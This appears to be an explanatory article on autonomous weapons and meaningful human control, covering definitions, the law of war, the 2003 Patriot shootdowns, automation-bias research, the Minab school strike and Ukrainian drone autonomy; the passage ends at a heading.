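# Autonomous weapons and meaningful human control: where NATO members and allies stand on armed drones that select targets

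## How autonomous weapons differ from remotely piloted drones

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that can select and attack targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Sea mines and the automatic guns that protect warships against missiles have long worked this way. A newer example is the small armed drone with an onboard camera and computer, which can fly to an area, find something that resembles a tank and dive into it without a person having chosen that target.

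Government experts have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Much of the discussion concerns "meaningful human control", a proposed requirement that people keep enough understanding, time and power over an attack to make the real decisions about it. The phrase has no agreed legal definition. States disagree about whether the law should require such control, and NATO members are also divided.

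A person flies a remotely piloted aircraft from a distance and decides on each weapon release, whereas an autonomous weapon finds its own targets. People and software share the work in several arrangements between these two, and the easiest way to tell the arrangements apart is to follow an attack from start to finish.

### Who performs each step of an attack

Lawyers and armed forces divide an attack into steps in various ways. Daragh Murray, a law lecturer at Queen Mary University of London, described three steps to a House of Lords inquiry: identifying, selecting and engaging a target (Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). Dividing an attack into seven steps shows more clearly where a person is no longer involved. A person or machine must search an area, detect an object, identify it, select that particular object for attack, approve the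 attack, engage (fire, or dive into the target) and assess the result.

| Step | MQ-9 Reaper | Drone that follows a marked target | Loitering munition that matches target profiles | Air defence system in automatic mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Crew, through the aircraft's sensors | Operator, on a video feed | Machine, inside an area that people set | Machine |
| Detect | Crew | Operator, sometimes with software that highlights objects | Machine | Machine |
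| Identify | Crew and intelligence analysts | Operator | Machine | Machine |
| Select | Crew or commander | Operator, by marking the target | Machine | Machine |
| Approve | Crew or commander, for this target | Operator, for this target | People, before launch, for a whole class of targets | People, on switching to automatic, for a whole class of threats |
| Engage | Crew | Machine steers the last stretch | Machine | Machine, unless the crew stops it |
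| Assess | Crew | People, often through another drone | People, if they have another way to look | Machine and crew |

The pilot and sensor operator of an MQ-9 Reaper, a large American drone, sit in a ground station, often in another country, and operate the aircraft over a satellite link. An aircraft like this can be highly automated without becoming an autonomous weapon. In *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, evidence to the same Lords inquiry, Christian Enemark argues that software could handle take-off, landing, navigation and manoeuvring without raising serious ethical concerns. His concern is who performs the "critical" functions of selecting and engaging targets.

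With terminal guidance, the operator finds a vehicle on the screen and marks it, and software then steers the drone through the final part of the attack. Earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 could keep pursuing a target the operator had selected even after the data link failed, according to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 legal analysis in Just Security. A person still chooses the target, but may be unable to call off the attack in its last seconds.

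The Switchblade and the Israeli Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, are both loitering munitions, one-way attack drones that can wait over an area before they strike. But the Harpy's operators do not pick its targets. It flies over a large area until it detects an enemy radar signal, then crashes into the source. Enemark notes that it needs no link to an operator to do this, although its design limits how long and how far it can fly. The people who launch it approve an attack on any hostile radar in that area during its flight, rather than on a particular one, and they may not know that the radar it hits exists.

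Such a weapon compares its sensor readings with a stored description called a target profile. The Harpy's profile is a radar signal; other weapons might use a heat signature or the outline of a vehicle. As a result, the vehicle or victim triggers the strike rather than the user, as Neil Davison explains in *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, written for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war. In *Target profiles* (2020), the British campaign group Article 36 proposed that negotiators build both their definition and their rules around target profiles.

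Modern forces have used this kind of autonomy longest in air defence. The Pentagon fielded the Patriot missile system and the Close-In Weapon System, a rapid-firing gun for ships, in the 1980s. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both worked on autonomy policy at the Pentagon, point out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* that both systems can detect and fire at incoming threats faster than any person. A ship's crew has no time to approve each shot at a missile that is seconds away, so it approves them all at once by switching the system to automatic, then monitors it.

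Few governments object to these defences, mostly because of where they are used and what they fire at. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) notes that militaries currently tend to use autonomous weapons only against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, and mostly where no civilians are present. Many of the weapons are stationary, and human operators supervise almost all of them in real time. A drone that searches a road for vehicles to attack has few of these features.

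### The same drone in three settings

Suppose a brigade sends a drone towards a road where scouts have reported enemy tanks. The drone carries a camera and software that recognises tanks. The aircraft stays the same throughout this example.

In one setting, the software finds a tank, draws a box around it on the operator's screen and waits for approval. The operator sees people in civilian clothes walking past the tank and refuses, then approves the attack a minute later, after they have gone. This setting keeps a human in the loop, meaning that each attack happens only if a person approves it.

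Now the brigade changes one option in the software. The box appears, a countdown begins, and the drone attacks at zero unless the operator presses stop. The human is "on the loop", supervising and able to intervene. How useful that supervision is depends on details the term doesn't specify, such as the length of the countdown, the quality of the picture and the number of other drones on the same screen. An operator with one drone and thirty seconds can exercise much the same judgement as before, which is almost certainly impossible with twenty drones and three seconds.

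In the last setting, the enemy jams the radio link, leaving the human out of the loop and unable to approve or stop an attack. If the operator had already approved the tank as a target, the drone may finish an attack that a person chose, but nobody can call it off if a car pulls up alongside. If the link failed before anyone had chosen a target, and the drone keeps searching and attacks the first tank it recognises, the drone has selected the target. The brigade could also have set the drone to abandon the mission when it lost contact, in which case there is no attack.

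The loop terms describe how people use a weapon at least as much as how engineers built it. Just Security gives the example of the American company Anduril's Altius drones, which can carry out a whole mission by themselves. Anduril has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final decision on each target, which puts the operator "in the loop". It would be hard to tell which description applied by inspecting the drone.

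### Competing definitions

The most influential national definition is in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". The 2012 version used the phrase "by a human operator", as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. Removing "human" did not change the meaning, because the current glossary defines an operator as a person.

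The directive uses a separate term, "operator-supervised autonomous weapon system", for a weapon that a person can supervise and stop, but still classes it as autonomous. The drone with the countdown falls within the definition, even though someone is watching it, because it can complete the attack without any input.

A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, is one whose users intend it to engage only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. This category includes the drone that loses its link after the operator has approved a tank, and "fire and forget" missiles that find their target after launch, provided that the crew's tactics make it as likely as possible that the missile's seeker will detect only the chosen target. Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous therefore depends partly on how the crew uses it. If one crew fired a missile at a ship it had located,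 and another fired an identical missile into a strait where it hoped to find a ship, only the first would be using a semi-autonomous weapon as the directive defines it.

A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a particular model of tank does not, so an order to attack any tank of that model leaves the selection to the machine. Just Security describes a case between the two, in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive. The directive does not make clear whether the drones may hunt the tanks one by one. If the drones then hit an unlawful target, it is also uncertain whether the commander who approved the original formation is responsible. A White House memorandum ordered an update of the directive in 2026, and it would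 be sensible to close this gap.

The ICRC defines autonomous weapons as those that select and apply force to targets without human intervention, which is close to the American definition. It adds that, once activated, such a weapon strikes when sensor data match a generalised target profile, so the user does not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where. A weapon that only navigates autonomously, or locks on to a target that someone has already defined, is not autonomous in this sense.

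The two definitions cover nearly the same weapons. Both include ship defence guns, the active protection systems that shoot down rockets aimed at a tank, and loitering munitions such as the Harpy. Neither includes the Reaper or the drone that homes in on a marked tank. They differ on mines. The ICRC counts a mine set off by its victim as a rudimentary autonomous weapon, because a sensor or pressure plate detonates it and no person chooses the moment. The Pentagon excludes mines from its directive.

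British military doctrine used to reserve the word "autonomous" for a system "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and of deciding on a course of action without depending on human oversight. No mine, ship gun or Harpy comes close to meeting that definition. Enemark suggests that it would cover only highly sophisticated systems that might emerge in the future, and Article 36 called it narrow and futuristic in *The new UK joint doctrine note, definitions of autonomy, and human control*. In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, Tom Watts told the Lords committee that the definition set a technical bar that machines might never reach and differed from what many other states were using. The Ministry of Defence has since withdrawn the doctrine, and the doctrine's page, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (JDP 0-30.2)*, now directs readers to a successor.

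Under the old wording, British ministers could promise that the country had no lethal autonomous weapons and no plans to develop any, a promise that barely restricted what Britain could do. Noam Lubell, a law professor at the University of Essex, told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that the United States and Britain had at times described the same systems in opposite ways, with one government saying that it used them under human supervision and the other that it did not have them and never would.

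Lubell concluded from this that almost any workable definition will cover radar-homing missiles that have been in service since the 1980s and will soon be outdated by new technology. He thought states would do better to clarify the rules that apply to all weapons. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, saw no problem in a definition that includes existing weapons. She favoured starting with a broad definition, then banning a small class of the weapons it covers and placing milder limits on the rest. Hinds's position seems stronger where a treaty is concerned, since Lubell accepted that a new legal instrument for a category of weapons would have to define the category. The Geneva negotiators agreed on a characterisation in 2026, though Horowitz and Kahn are careful not to call it a definition.

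### Why "autonomous" and "AI" are not the same

Autonomy describes which tasks a weapon performs without a person, while artificial intelligence (AI) is one family of techniques for performing them. The ICRC says that an autonomous weapon may use AI but need not. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that a Pentagon official said much the same when the current directive appeared. A landmine, for example, contains no AI but is autonomous under the ICRC's definition. A Reaper would remain a remotely piloted aircraft even if its crew used AI to flag vehicles in hours of video.

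Official definitions sometimes tie autonomy to AI. POST's *Automation in Military Operations* (2022), a briefing from the British parliament's science office, quotes a definition from the government's defence laboratory that describes an autonomous system as one that uses AI to determine its own course of action. Under that definition, a Harpy that matches radar signals with conventional electronics might not qualify as autonomous, even if it finds and attacks a radar without an operator.

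Confusing autonomous weapons with military AI matters because a rule about one will miss much of the other. Limits on autonomous weapons do not cover decision-support software, which recommends targets to commanders and which Horowitz and Kahn place at an earlier stage of military operations. Murray told the Lords committee that AI might identify a target from intelligence data and pass it on for an ordinary fighter jet to attack. The weapon in that case is not autonomous, but the software may have had more influence on who gets hit than anything on the aircraft. For this reason, Lubell thought AI was the more important of the two subjects. Enemark adds that giving AI more of a weapon's functions can reduce human control to an unacceptable level well before the weapon becomes fully autonomous.

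The AI in drones also differs from the AI most people have used. A computer that fits inside a small weapon runs software for a narrow task, such as recognising vehicles. Horowitz and Kahn doubt that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, would at present add anything useful to such weapons, and expect that they would make testing much harder.

AI does change the legal problem, though. Engineers can state in advance what signal will make a Harpy attack, but they have a much harder time predicting what a trained image recogniser will classify as a tank in fog, under camouflage netting, or when the enemy has built something to fool it.

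### What the law of war already requires

International humanitarian law, also called the law of war, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to other weapons, and the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) reaffirmed this in 2019. Three of its rules govern attacks, and each requires judgements about the particular situation.

The rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. A tank or warship is a military objective by its nature and will probably still be one when the drone arrives. Other objects are military objectives only while they are put to military use. The ICRC gives the example of utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over. A weapon that looks for trucks of that shape may well strike similar ones carrying fleeing civilians. People are even harder to classify, because soldiers are protected from the moment they surrender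 or are too badly wounded to fight, and a soldier laying down a rifle can look much the same to a sensor as one about to raise it.

Proportionality forbids an attack expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. A tank on a road may be a lawful target at noon but an unlawful one ten minutes later, when a bus has stopped beside it. The tank's military value can also change, for instance if the battle has moved elsewhere. Enemark adds that there is no common unit for measuring a life against a military objective, and doubts that software could ever make that comparison.

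Under the rule of precautions, attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that minimize civilian harm, and cancel or suspend an attack if it turns out to be unlawful. The duty to cancel is the most relevant to drones. The ICRC interprets the rule as sometimes requiring a commander to choose a weapon that lets a person intervene, or one that is not autonomous, where that is feasible and would spare civilians. The ICRC also says that a self-deactivation feature alone does not satisfy the rule.

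With a Reaper, a person can make these judgements while looking at the target, as the weapon leaves the aircraft. For an autonomous weapon, the ICRC argues that the attack begins at activation, the last point at which a person can assess anything. On this view, the commander must be satisfied at activation that every strike the weapon might make will be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as it stays active, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. That is manageable for an hour over open sea but looks close to impossible for a day over a town, and the ICRC concludes that users must severely restrict the area, the duration and the kinds of target. Lawyers disagree about when an attack begins, and the ICRC is campaigning for a new treaty, so some governments would accept less of this reasoning than others.

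Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This process, called weapons review, considers the weapon in its normal or expected use. If nobody can direct the weapon at a specific military objective, or limit its effects as the law requires, it is indiscriminate by nature and no state may use it anywhere. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but the U.S. Department of Defense requires a legal review whenever it buys or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

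Software makes legal review harder. Reviewers must be able to predict what the weapon will do, and the ICRC argues that a system too opaque for its users to understand or predict is unlawful for that reason alone. A change that affects how a weapon selects or engages targets calls for a new review, which is hard to keep up with when a drone's makers keep retraining its recognition software. If the software goes on learning after launch, the drone may no longer behave as it did when reviewers examined it. A weapon that passes review is also lawful only in the conditions the reviewers considered. A drone that reliably recognises tanks in open country could pass, but a commander who sent it into a crowded suburb could still break the law.

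## Whether people must control each use of force

The law of war requires people to judge whether an attack is lawful, but it does not specify how long before impact they may make that judgement or how specific it must be to the target. "Meaningful human control" is the best-known proposal for a minimum level of human involvement.

### What meaningful human control would require

The British group Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control" and developed it in briefing papers for diplomats from November 2013, according to *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute. The group's full wording was "meaningful human control over individual attacks".

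Article 36's (2016) background paper for the Geneva talks starts from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The second is that someone who presses a "fire" button because a computer prompts it, without understanding the situation, has no real control either. "Meaningful" therefore marks a threshold somewhere above button-pressing. The group agrees that the word, which critics call vague, needs further definition, but points out that negotiators would also have to define "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient".

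Article 36's own requirements are first that users understand how the weapon works, including which objects will match its target profiles, intended or not, and how much blast it will produce. Users must also know the target area and which civilians are likely to be there. That knowledge goes out of date as people come and go, and a larger area contains more that a commander cannot foresee. Article 36 therefore argues that, in equally complex surroundings, a longer flight or a wider search always means less control. However, a commander may understand a large area of open sea better than a small area of land.

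Someone must then decide to activate the weapon while the information is still good. If the weapon stays active for long, people may also need a way to stop it. The last requirement is accountability, which the group extends beyond the commander to the people who build and maintain the weapon and supply the intelligence.

Article 36 does not require a person to approve every shot. It accepts that a single attack, in the legal sense, can include several strikes on several objects, but it objects to a machine that moves from one attack to the next, or sets its own military objectives, without fresh human judgement. A brigade that had just located a tank formation could probably release a drone against it for a few minutes and meet this requirement, even if nobody watched the final dive. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) defines meaningful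 human control more strictly, as control over the selection and engagement of targets. That definition would seem to exclude the brigade's drone if it picked out the individual tanks.

### Arguments for requiring it

Article 36 argues that the law addresses people, since Additional Protocol I gives the duty to take precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". A machine that fires at heat patterns typical of armoured vehicles is carrying out a process that a commander expects to produce lawful results, rather than applying the rule of distinction itself. Better software would not affect this argument, which is about who must judge rather than how well a machine performs.

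A government that wants autonomous weapons could accept all of that and reply that the commander does exercise judgment, but before launch. The group concedes that existing law does not straightforwardly impose narrow limits on what the machine may do afterwards. It fears that states will describe larger and larger operations as one "attack", until a single decision covers a whole district for a day. The legal argument is therefore a good reason to limit an attack's area and duration, but a much weaker reason to require a person to approve each target.

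Human Rights Watch adds that human control promotes accountability for unlawful acts. Suppose a drone mistakes an ambulance for an armoured personnel carrier and attacks it. War crimes generally require intent or something close to it, and neither the commander nor the programmer intended to hit an ambulance, so a court may have nobody to convict. David Omand, a former director of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, argues in Engelsberg Ideas' *Drone warfare with a moral code* that the commander "who set the weights" is accountable. He imagines software that trades military effect against civilian harm according to weights that commanders choose in advance, and that logs each calculation. Investigators could study the log, whereas a soldier's three-second decision under fire leaves them very little evidence. His proposal would help if a commander had chosen reckless weights, but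 it would help less in the ambulance case, where the weights may have been fine and the recognition software wrong.

The argument from dignity does not depend on outcomes. Human Rights Watch holds that any decision to use force demands great care and respect for the value of human life. On this view, it is wrong to kill people because a sensor reading matched a stored pattern, even if a soldier in the same position would also have fired. One reply is that an artillery crew firing at map coordinates does not consider its victims individually either. The dignity argument is probably strongest against weapons whose target profiles describe people, and gives little reason to object to a gun that shoots down missiles.

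Engineers as well as campaigners worry that autonomous weapons are unpredictable. *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI into Weapons* (Cummings, 2026) treats the failures of driverless cars as a warning to armed forces and recommends more partnerships for testing AI. American companies must report crashes involving the driverless cars they run on public roads, but armed forces rarely publish anything comparable about their drones. Defenders of autonomous weapons can argue that soldiers never know the exact effects of any weapon, which Article 36 accepts, and that enough testing could make a drone as predictable as a shell. That seems achievable for a drone that attacks ships in a known stretch of sea, but less plausible for one that searches a town, because no test programme could cover everything its camera might capture.

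### Arguments against requiring it

By 2016, Britain was arguing that no new law was needed to prevent the development of lethal autonomous weapons. Article 36 complained in *Human control and autonomous weapons* (2016) that the government had offered no substantive rationale. One possible rationale is that distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to every weapon, so a commander who releases a drone without being able to foresee its effects is arguably breaking the law already. The group's best reply is that these rules apply to "an attack", and that states with autonomous weapons are tempted to broaden that term. National weapons reviews would offer little protection if the reviewers adopted the broader meaning too.

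A more practical objection is that enemy jamming can cut the radio link an operator needs to approve an attack, as drone crews in Ukraine know well. A rule requiring live approval would therefore make many drones useless where armies most need them. This is a strong argument against requiring constant contact, but a weak one against limits that people set before launch. A person can choose the target before the link fails, or confine the drone to a small area for a few minutes and set it to abandon the mission after that.

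Missile defence leaves even less time for people to decide. Omand imagines a British or French warship in the Strait of Hormuz with seconds to respond to a swarm of drones, and concludes that the human role has to shift from making each decision to setting the rules and supervising. That is hard to dispute for a ship under attack, but it does not apply to a drone hunting trucks behind the front, because the attacker chooses when to strike and can often wait. Omand also accepts that fighting at sea raises easier ethical problems than fighting in a crowded city.

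His broader worry is that adversaries will not hold back. He asserts that Russia and China have already fielded weapons that attack without a human in the loop, although he names no particular system, and he considers a treaty to ban them unrealistic. At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each side does better by arming whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if both had shown restraint. He said that fast Russian and Chinese progress made it more urgent both to develop military AI and to work on its responsible use, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*. Only 35 of the 85 countries at the summit signed its non-binding declaration, and the United States and China were not among them.

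The dilemma exists only where restraint reduces military strength. Some limits would weaken an army, such as a ban on attacking after a drone loses its link to its operator. Others would have little effect on its strength, because an army already has reasons to avoid weapons that hit the wrong things, including its own side's aircraft.

Machines may make fewer mistakes than people, which, if true, would be the most important objection to requiring human control. Omand used to doubt it. In 2014 he chaired a commission on drones which concluded that nobody could use the technology of the time to program autonomous weapons for ground operations that complied with the Geneva Conventions. He has changed his mind since the arrival of generative AI. He now thinks developers should be able to train an AI to act ethically, in the limited sense of applying trade-offs that people have worked out in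 advance, and that this would probably lead to fewer errors than human decisions under pressure.

Omand offers no error rates, and the evidence from current systems is not encouraging. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, says in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) that automatic targeting misses more than half of targets because of camouflage. This does not refute Omand, because missing a hidden tank is a much safer mistake than attacking a bus. A fair comparison would measure how often people and machines make both kinds of error in the same conditions. A fault in recognition software also affects more decisions than one tired soldier's mistake, because it recurs in every drone that carries the software.

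Even after changing his mind, Omand wants these weapons to remain under "meaningful human authority, although not individual human decision". His position is closer to Article 36's than it first appears, because the two disagree mainly about how much one human decision may cover.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Requiring human approval is useful only if the person who approves an attack really controls it. The Patriot air defence system is an unusually well-documented test of this. It has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each engagement, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The two incidents made up 18% of Patriot's engagements in the war, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called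 unacceptable.

The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait on 22 March when the Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, the battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They sent an electronic query to the aircraft's identification system, got no reply and fired, as their rules of engagement allowed.

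The inquiry found many contributory factors. The aircraft's identification system had a fault its crew did not know about. The battery lacked one set of identification codes, and its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew could see little of the wider air picture. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might fire, and were broad enough to fit a descending jet. If the battery's crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed, but the Army had trained them to engage early and trust the system.

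Commanders then tried to add a human check by leaving the batteries in automatic mode but keeping their launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before anything fired. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes how this failed in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Radar interference produced a track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare, but in automatic mode that was enough for the first available launcher to fire. The interceptor searched for a missile with its own seeker, found the F/A-18 and destroyed it.

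A person approved the attack on the Tornado. The officer whose order led to the second launch had not meant to fire, but an Army board recommended a reprimand for that officer for failing to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought the reprimand unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. His account suggests that keeping a person at the controls does not close the responsibility gap and may only provide someone to blame.

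In 1992, Hawley warned the Army about relying on automatic mode. He writes that systems like Patriot were already required to have "positive human control", but that officials never clearly defined the term and in practice it could mean little more than having somebody at the console. He thinks people are very bad at watching an automated system for hours and then intervening correctly at short notice, so such a system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

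By July 2003 an Army briefing had recommended that crews run Patriot manually, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, also called for more operator oversight and control, but it judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage or casualties. After the second shootdown, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for anyone to seek permission, so Hawley thinks the order effectively removed Patriot from combat.

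### Illustration: civilian traffic and false alarms

The Defense Science Board also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 to one. With so many friendly aircraft in view, even a very rare error was likely to happen eventually.

The same arithmetic applies to a drone that searches a road. Suppose 1,000 vehicles pass, 50 of them military. The drone's classifier flags 95% of the military vehicles (its sensitivity) and 5% of the civilian ones (its false alarm rate). These figures are invented, and the table shows half-vehicles because its counts are averages.

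| | Flagged as military | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 47.5 | 2.5 | 50 |
| Civilian vehicles | 47.5 | 902.5 | 950 |

Half of the flagged vehicles are civilian, even though a manufacturer could truthfully advertise the classifier as 95% accurate. If 500 of the 1,000 vehicles were military, the same software would flag 475 military vehicles and only 25 civilian ones. Its false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.26% to match that proportion on the original road. A test on a range full of tanks is therefore a poor guide to how the drone will perform in ordinary traffic, and a commander who does not know the mix of vehicles cannot tell how far to trust the drone.

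### How people respond to a machine's advice

A human operator could in principle remove the false alarms, but automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, can make this less likely.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a simulated drone mission. In the first experiment, 135 participants saw a rapid series of images with symbols marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A humanoid robot gave its opinion, and the participants chose again before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot described itself as fallible, and its opinions were random.

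When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases. Their accuracy fell from 72.1% on their first attempt to 53.8% after the robot disagreed, little better than chance. They could look at the final image for as long as they liked, so a deadline does not explain the result. However, the researchers made the task difficult on purpose and never told participants whether they had been right, so nobody could discover that the robot was useless. They also stress that the task did not imitate real military procedures.

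A simpler experiment had a similar result. In *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence*, 35% of participants identified a particular person as a terrorist after learning that an AI had, while nobody who judged alone chose that person. Many who copied the AI explained that they believed AI did not make mistakes.

Military training may reduce automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the West Point military academy with 702 members of the public in nine countries. Participants identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than the public and trusted the algorithm more appropriately. But they were volunteers answering a survey that typically took 12 minutes, and the Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado was also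 fully trained. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people can learn to question a machine than that they will do so in combat.

Operators may supervise software less effectively as it becomes more accurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 paper by Lyell and Coiera, who reported that people make more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with erratic ones. An operator who has seen the software identify 500 vehicles correctly has little reason to check the next one carefully.

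People also make the opposite mistake and override a system that is right. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, substituted their own judgement. Omand hopes machines would avoid this kind of error.

### Illustration: one operator and forty drones

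Even a well-trained operator can do only so much in the time available. Suppose one person supervises 40 drones, and each sends a target for approval every ten minutes. The operator would have 15 seconds for each decision, with no allowance for rest or talking to anyone. The crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute for a single decision.

Fifteen seconds is the average gap between proposals. If they arrive at random, more than a quarter will come within five seconds of the previous one. If a proper check takes two minutes, one operator can manage five drones at this rate, and 40 drones need eight operators. A force that wants real human approval would have to employ that many operators or settle for fewer proposals. Otherwise the operator may well start approving whatever appears, and on the road in the earlier illustration, about half of those attacks would hit civilian vehicles.

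### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The strike is relevant to human control because American planners were using Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence and coordinates attacks. Tomahawks normally fly to a location that planners have chosen, and there is no reported evidence that an autonomous weapon took part.

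The US strike on an Iranian school killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Military Times gives a total of at least 168, citing UN and Iranian officials. The site had once been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound. Satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls beside a football pitch. The school also had its own website. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, but officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation said some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States had carried out the strike.

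Much of the explanation comes from those officials, who spoke anonymously about findings that the Pentagon had not released by late September. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* and other articles attribute the same account to Bloomberg, so the wide coverage adds little independent confirmation. According to the officials, American records still classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst had noticed changes as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The old entry went into Maven, and the site appeared among the recommended targets for the first day. Maven had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and some staff expected it to flag outdated intelligence. No specialist in preventing civilian harm reviewed the site. Cuts had left Central Command, which ran the attack, with one such specialist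 instead of ten.

Accounts differ on how far the software was to blame. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Former military officials have blamed people rather than AI. The officials' complaint about over-reliance is compatible with both statements, since software can work as designed while its users stop checking. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, says that humans kept the final authority over what to attack, and The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that the reporting does not establish that an AI independently chose the school. More than 120 House Democrats asked in March whether a person had verified the target, and accounts published since then include no public answer from the Pentagon. It is unclear whether a civilian-harm review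 would have caught the mistake.

The legal dispute is about how serious the failure was. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, and said the US failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". The mission's report is not binding. The Pentagon declined to comment on it, and a senior administration official said the United States does not target civilians.

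If the officials' account is right, planners knew what the missiles would do and where they would land, but they lacked one of Article 36's basic requirements, accurate information about the place. A rule requiring only a person's approval would not have protected the school. An unnamed source in the Los Angeles Times article said that Palantir added a function to Maven after the strike that rechecks the intelligence behind a target, and that it has already caught some anomalies.

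## Ukraine and drones that finish an attack without an operator

People in a command centre had the help of software when they chose where to send the missiles that hit the school in Minab. In Ukraine, more and more of the software runs on the weapon itself and keeps working after the crew loses contact.

### The steps that drones now automate

Many of the attack drones on the Ukrainian front are small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies through a live camera feed. The pilot needs a radio link until impact, and both armies have become good at jamming it. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes portable Russian jammers that protect valuable equipment within about 200 to 300 metres. These jammers cut the link during the drone's final approach.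 Other jammers cover much larger areas, hills and buildings can also block the signal, and Ukrainian jamming often interferes with Ukrainian drones.

Terminal guidance lets a drone finish its attack after jamming cuts its link to the pilot. CSIS describes a module costing $50 to $100 in which one algorithm tracks the target the pilot has marked while another flies the drone. The pilot can lock on from outside the jammer's range, before the link is lost.

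Navigation is a separate problem that matters most for the long-range drones Ukraine sends into Russia. They must cross a belt of jamming about 60 kilometres wide along the border, often on a route with more than 1,000 waypoints. An onboard computer can locate the drone without satellite navigation by comparing the camera's view with stored satellite images. Even so, the Lyutyi, a drone reportedly responsible for up to 80% of successful attacks on Russian refineries, still made its final approach mainly under manual control when CSIS studied it.

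Target recognition comes closest to turning a drone into an autonomous weapon. CSIS reports that the software's recognition range has grown from 300 metres to about a kilometre in combat and up to two in good conditions. One Ukrainian kit, ZIR, can identify tanks, artillery and infantry, but also civilian cars and minivans. An operator may still have to confirm each target the software identifies, but a manufacturer might be able to remove that step with very little change.

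### Hit rates and numbers

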